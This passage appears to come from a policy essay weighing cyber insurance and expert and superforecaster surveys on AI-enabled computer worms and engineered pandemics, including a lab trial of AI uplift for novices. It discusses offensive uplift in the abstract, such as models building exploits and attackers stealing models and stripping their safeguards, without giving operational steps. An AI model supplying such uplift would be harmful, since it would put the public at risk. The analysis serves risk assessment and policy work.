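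Much of the evidence that this works comes from security vendors, which have a commercial interest in the findings. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey by one vendor, Delinea, in which 96 percent of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos, another vendor, found that 76 percent had invested in their defenses in order to apply. These surveys measure spending and don't show that the buyers suffered fewer break-ins.

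A better study, by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, used a large American insurance broker's records from 2019 to 2022. Insurers relied mostly on applicants' own answers to questionnaires, although outside scans of their systems may predict claims better. Security scores had no meaningful effect on the premiums that small companies paid, and insurers controlled risk mainly by limiting the amount of cover. Ning found no sign that companies became careless once they had insurance. The data come from only one broker, and the detailed analysis covers only 2021 and 2022.

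Premium discounts would have to be large to change behavior. As Pain and Romanosky note, saving $10,000 won't persuade a company to spend $100,000 on security. Refusing cover is a stronger threat, but it works less well while insurers compete for customers, because a rejected company can try another insurer.

Insurers also have no influence over companies that don't buy insurance, including most of the smallest businesses, which cheap AI labor has made worth attacking. Swiss Re estimates that 60 to 70 percent of large corporations have cyber cover, compared with only 5 to 10 percent of the smallest businesses.

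## Expert forecasts of worms and engineered pandemics

Worldwide computer worms and engineered pandemics have been too rare for anyone to estimate their chances from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Only two worldwide worms have done $1 billion of damage since 2009, and no engineered pandemic has happened. Researchers have instead asked people to estimate the chances, usually experts in the subject and "superforecasters", people with unusually good results in forecasting tournaments.

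### A worm that many more people could build

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. They argue that the hardest part of making one is the "elite exploit", a method of breaking in that needs no action by the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely, gives at least administrator control, and works on more than 10 million machines. They estimate that such an exploit sells for around $10 million.

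In the scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with an open-weight AI model that has no safeguards, can build an elite exploit in three months. Respondents guessed that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers, so 2,500 to 25,000 would gain this ability. If one in a thousand of them used it to release a worm, there would be roughly 3 to 25 worms.

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group they multiply the chance that it is able to launch such a worm within a year by the chance that someone in it is willing. If the results are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack is

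1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Suppose that states are certainly able to attack but only 3 percent likely to be willing, that lone hackers are 50 percent likely to be willing but only 10 percent likely to be able, and that no other group matters. The chance of an attack is then about 8 percent, and it rises to 32 percent if AI raises the lone hackers' chance of being able to 60 percent. All of the increase comes from people who already wanted to attack but couldn't.

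In July and August 2025, they also collected overall estimates from 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts, who had first read a 16-page version of the report without its own estimates. In a second round around the New Year, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered questions about attackers' ability and willingness. The table gives the median overall estimates for 2026.

| Estimate for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | With AI as in the scenario |
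|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The forecast chances of a highly damaging worm without further AI progress fit the record fairly well. One worm, NotPetya, did $10 billion of damage in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025, a rate of about 6 percent a year. The forecasts of expected damage do not fit the record, since WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call their respondents' damage figures implausible.

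The rarest outcomes may be part of the explanation. The median expert put the chance of worms doing between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year at about 0.1 percent. If the damage were $5 trillion, that chance alone would add about $5 billion to the yearly average, although Halstead and Righetti put the worst plausible worm at around $150 billion. The relative increase is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because someone who overestimates the damage in both cases can still be right about the ratio.

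The five-group model gives a smaller figure, an extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm. It leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, which raises the estimate. It also leaves out worms that change their approach as they spread, like the one from Toronto, which did not need an elite exploit, and this omission lowers the estimate.

### Safeguards and a four-month head start

Halstead and Righetti then asked about two less permissive ways of releasing the same AI. In one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and guards against attempts to trick it. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted groups that search for software flaws get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else can download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both policies to lower the risk of a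 $10 billion worm, but individuals disagreed widely about how much.

Respondents thought the safeguards would mostly stop less skilled hackers, while more capable ones might steal the model, strip its protections and sell exploits to others. Several doubted that four months would give defenders enough time, and some argued that the later release would undo much of the benefit.

Their doubts are reasonable. Halstead and Righetti think 90 percent of users of common software install a repair within two weeks to three months. If a software company first needed six weeks to find and repair a flaw, the total time at the slower end of that range would exceed the head start. Defenders would also miss some flaws, and a worm can spread through just one.

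Selected defenders later had Claude Mythos Preview for about five months before a comparable open-weight model came out, which is close to the head-start policy. The median expert in the survey had expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both dates for each group). Halstead and Righetti write that the forecasts "now appear conservative".

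Their main reason is Mythos, which turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times. An earlier Claude model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. But none of the exploits Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite exploit, and expert teams with large budgets had produced them. Halstead and Righetti therefore don't treat the scenario as fulfilled, though they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would fulfill it.

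### Epidemics that people cause

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest survey on AI and biological weapons. It covers 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The researchers approached about 1,500 experts, and only about 3 percent took part. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 percent. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 7 percent over 25 years.

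When asked to suppose that AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at solving problems with experiments, the experts raised their median estimate to 1.5 percent a year, or about 31 percent over 25 years. Most respondents did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

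Another question concerned an AI that enables half of non-experts to make a live flu virus. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent in that case, but at 0.4 percent if governments also took two measures. The first would require developers to keep their strongest models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, and the second would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. By this estimate, the two measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk.

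### Restrictions and distributed defense

These answers provide little evidence about decentralized hardening. The two measures against epidemics are a public rule for intermediaries and direct control of AI capabilities. Both make a release less likely, but they don't make people harder to infect the way respirators or cleaner air would. A law on DNA orders would still hinder an attacker who used an open-weight model, but the restrictions on models would not. The 0.4 percent estimate is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much of the protection would remain if capable open-weight models were already available.

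The worm survey comes closer to testing distributed defense, because a head start for software companies helps only if millions of owners install the repairs. Its respondents expected some benefit but had little confidence that four months would be enough. A broader survey of national security professionals, covering policymakers, military planners and technical experts (Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*), found similarly mixed views. According to Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten said AI would very likely improve every kind of cyber defense on the list, yet 57 percent said it was helping attackers more in the near term.

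Forecasters are also unsure that governments will impose restrictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking a single release would be a much smaller step than the lasting controls behind the 0.4 percent estimate. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, but the order didn't count because the models were already on the market.

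### When the forecasters saw a result

A follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, compared 77 people's forecasts of a laboratory trial with its results. In the trial, by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices no measurable advantage on the core tasks.

| Share of novices who would complete all the core tasks | Without AI | With AI |
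|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, although the groups were small enough that chance could account for some of the difference. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament also gave lower estimates of most biological risks than experts did. Their closer forecasts here are some reason to prefer their lower figures, but only for questions of this kind. Both groups predicted that AI would match virologists on a written test much later than it did. Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

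After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates. The median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of the 65 did not change theirs. Their median would rise to only 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, presumably because they think an attacker faces obstacles besides laboratory skill.

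Even the starting figure of 0.3 percent is puzzling. In the earlier survey, the median expert had said that the risk would be 1.5 percent once AI matched the virologists, which it had done by the time Parry and colleagues began their survey. The respondents were not the same group, but the contrast suggests that people may not revise their estimates as much as they predict. The test may also have seemed a better sign of danger before AI passed it.

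### Different questions, different numbers

A forecast can depend as much on small changes in the question as on the forecasters' views. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) covers only deliberate attacks by one to five people acting independently. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a much broader question about serious outbreaks among people, animals or plants.

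| Forecasters | Event | Median or group estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 46 experts, Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 |
| 11 reviewers, Righetti | Epidemic that a very small group starts deliberately, over 10,000 deaths | 0.1% a year |
| RAND's online crowd, October 2025 | Bioengineering causes a serious outbreak in people, animals or plants | 7% before 2030, or about 1.7% a year |

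None of these comes close to the devastation Bostrom describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked experts about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. These estimates cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, not only engineered pandemics.

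### Small panels and few outcomes

With so few respondents, one person can change the median substantially. If four experts put a risk at 2, 5, 30 and 60 percent, the median is 17.5 percent, but it falls to 5 percent if the one who said 30 percent drops out. A median also hides disagreement. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a difference of at least 200-fold.

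Respondents' answers also depend on what they read beforehand. Righetti showed his six experts and five superforecasters a draft containing his own estimates. He thought that AI able to coach people in laboratory work and planning would raise the yearly risk from 0.15 to 1 percent, and his reviewers' medians were 0.1 and 0.6 percent. Their agreement is weak evidence that he was right, because they started from his numbers. Williams and colleagues' respondents did not see his estimates but had less information, a trade-off Righetti acknowledges. Halstead and Righetti withheld their numbers but gave respondents a paper about the threat, and some of the experts had commented on earlier drafts. Respondents' belief that elite exploits are the main obstacle may partly repeat that material.

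For a long time, outcomes will provide little evidence about which forecasts are accurate. The chance of ten years without a human-caused epidemic is 97 percent if the true yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and still 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent, so ten years without one would barely help distinguish the two. Even if an epidemic occurred, scientists might not agree on whether humans caused it, as they still disagree about whether Covid came from a laboratory.

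Short-term forecasts are easier to score, but a single result is weak evidence of accuracy. RAND's crowd gave a 4 percent chance to a serious attack on critical infrastructure in the G20 countries, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded that none happened. No attack would also have been the likely outcome if the true chance had been 20 percent.

The surveys are more useful for finding where people disagree. In the worm survey, respondents differed most over how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level criminal groups and hackers are. Researchers can investigate both questions, and they can also ask forecasters to predict results that experiments will soon test. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' second round expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the laboratory trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Models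 from 2026 no longer give some of the bad advice that held back novices in the first trial, so a repeat could show within months whether those forecasts are too low.
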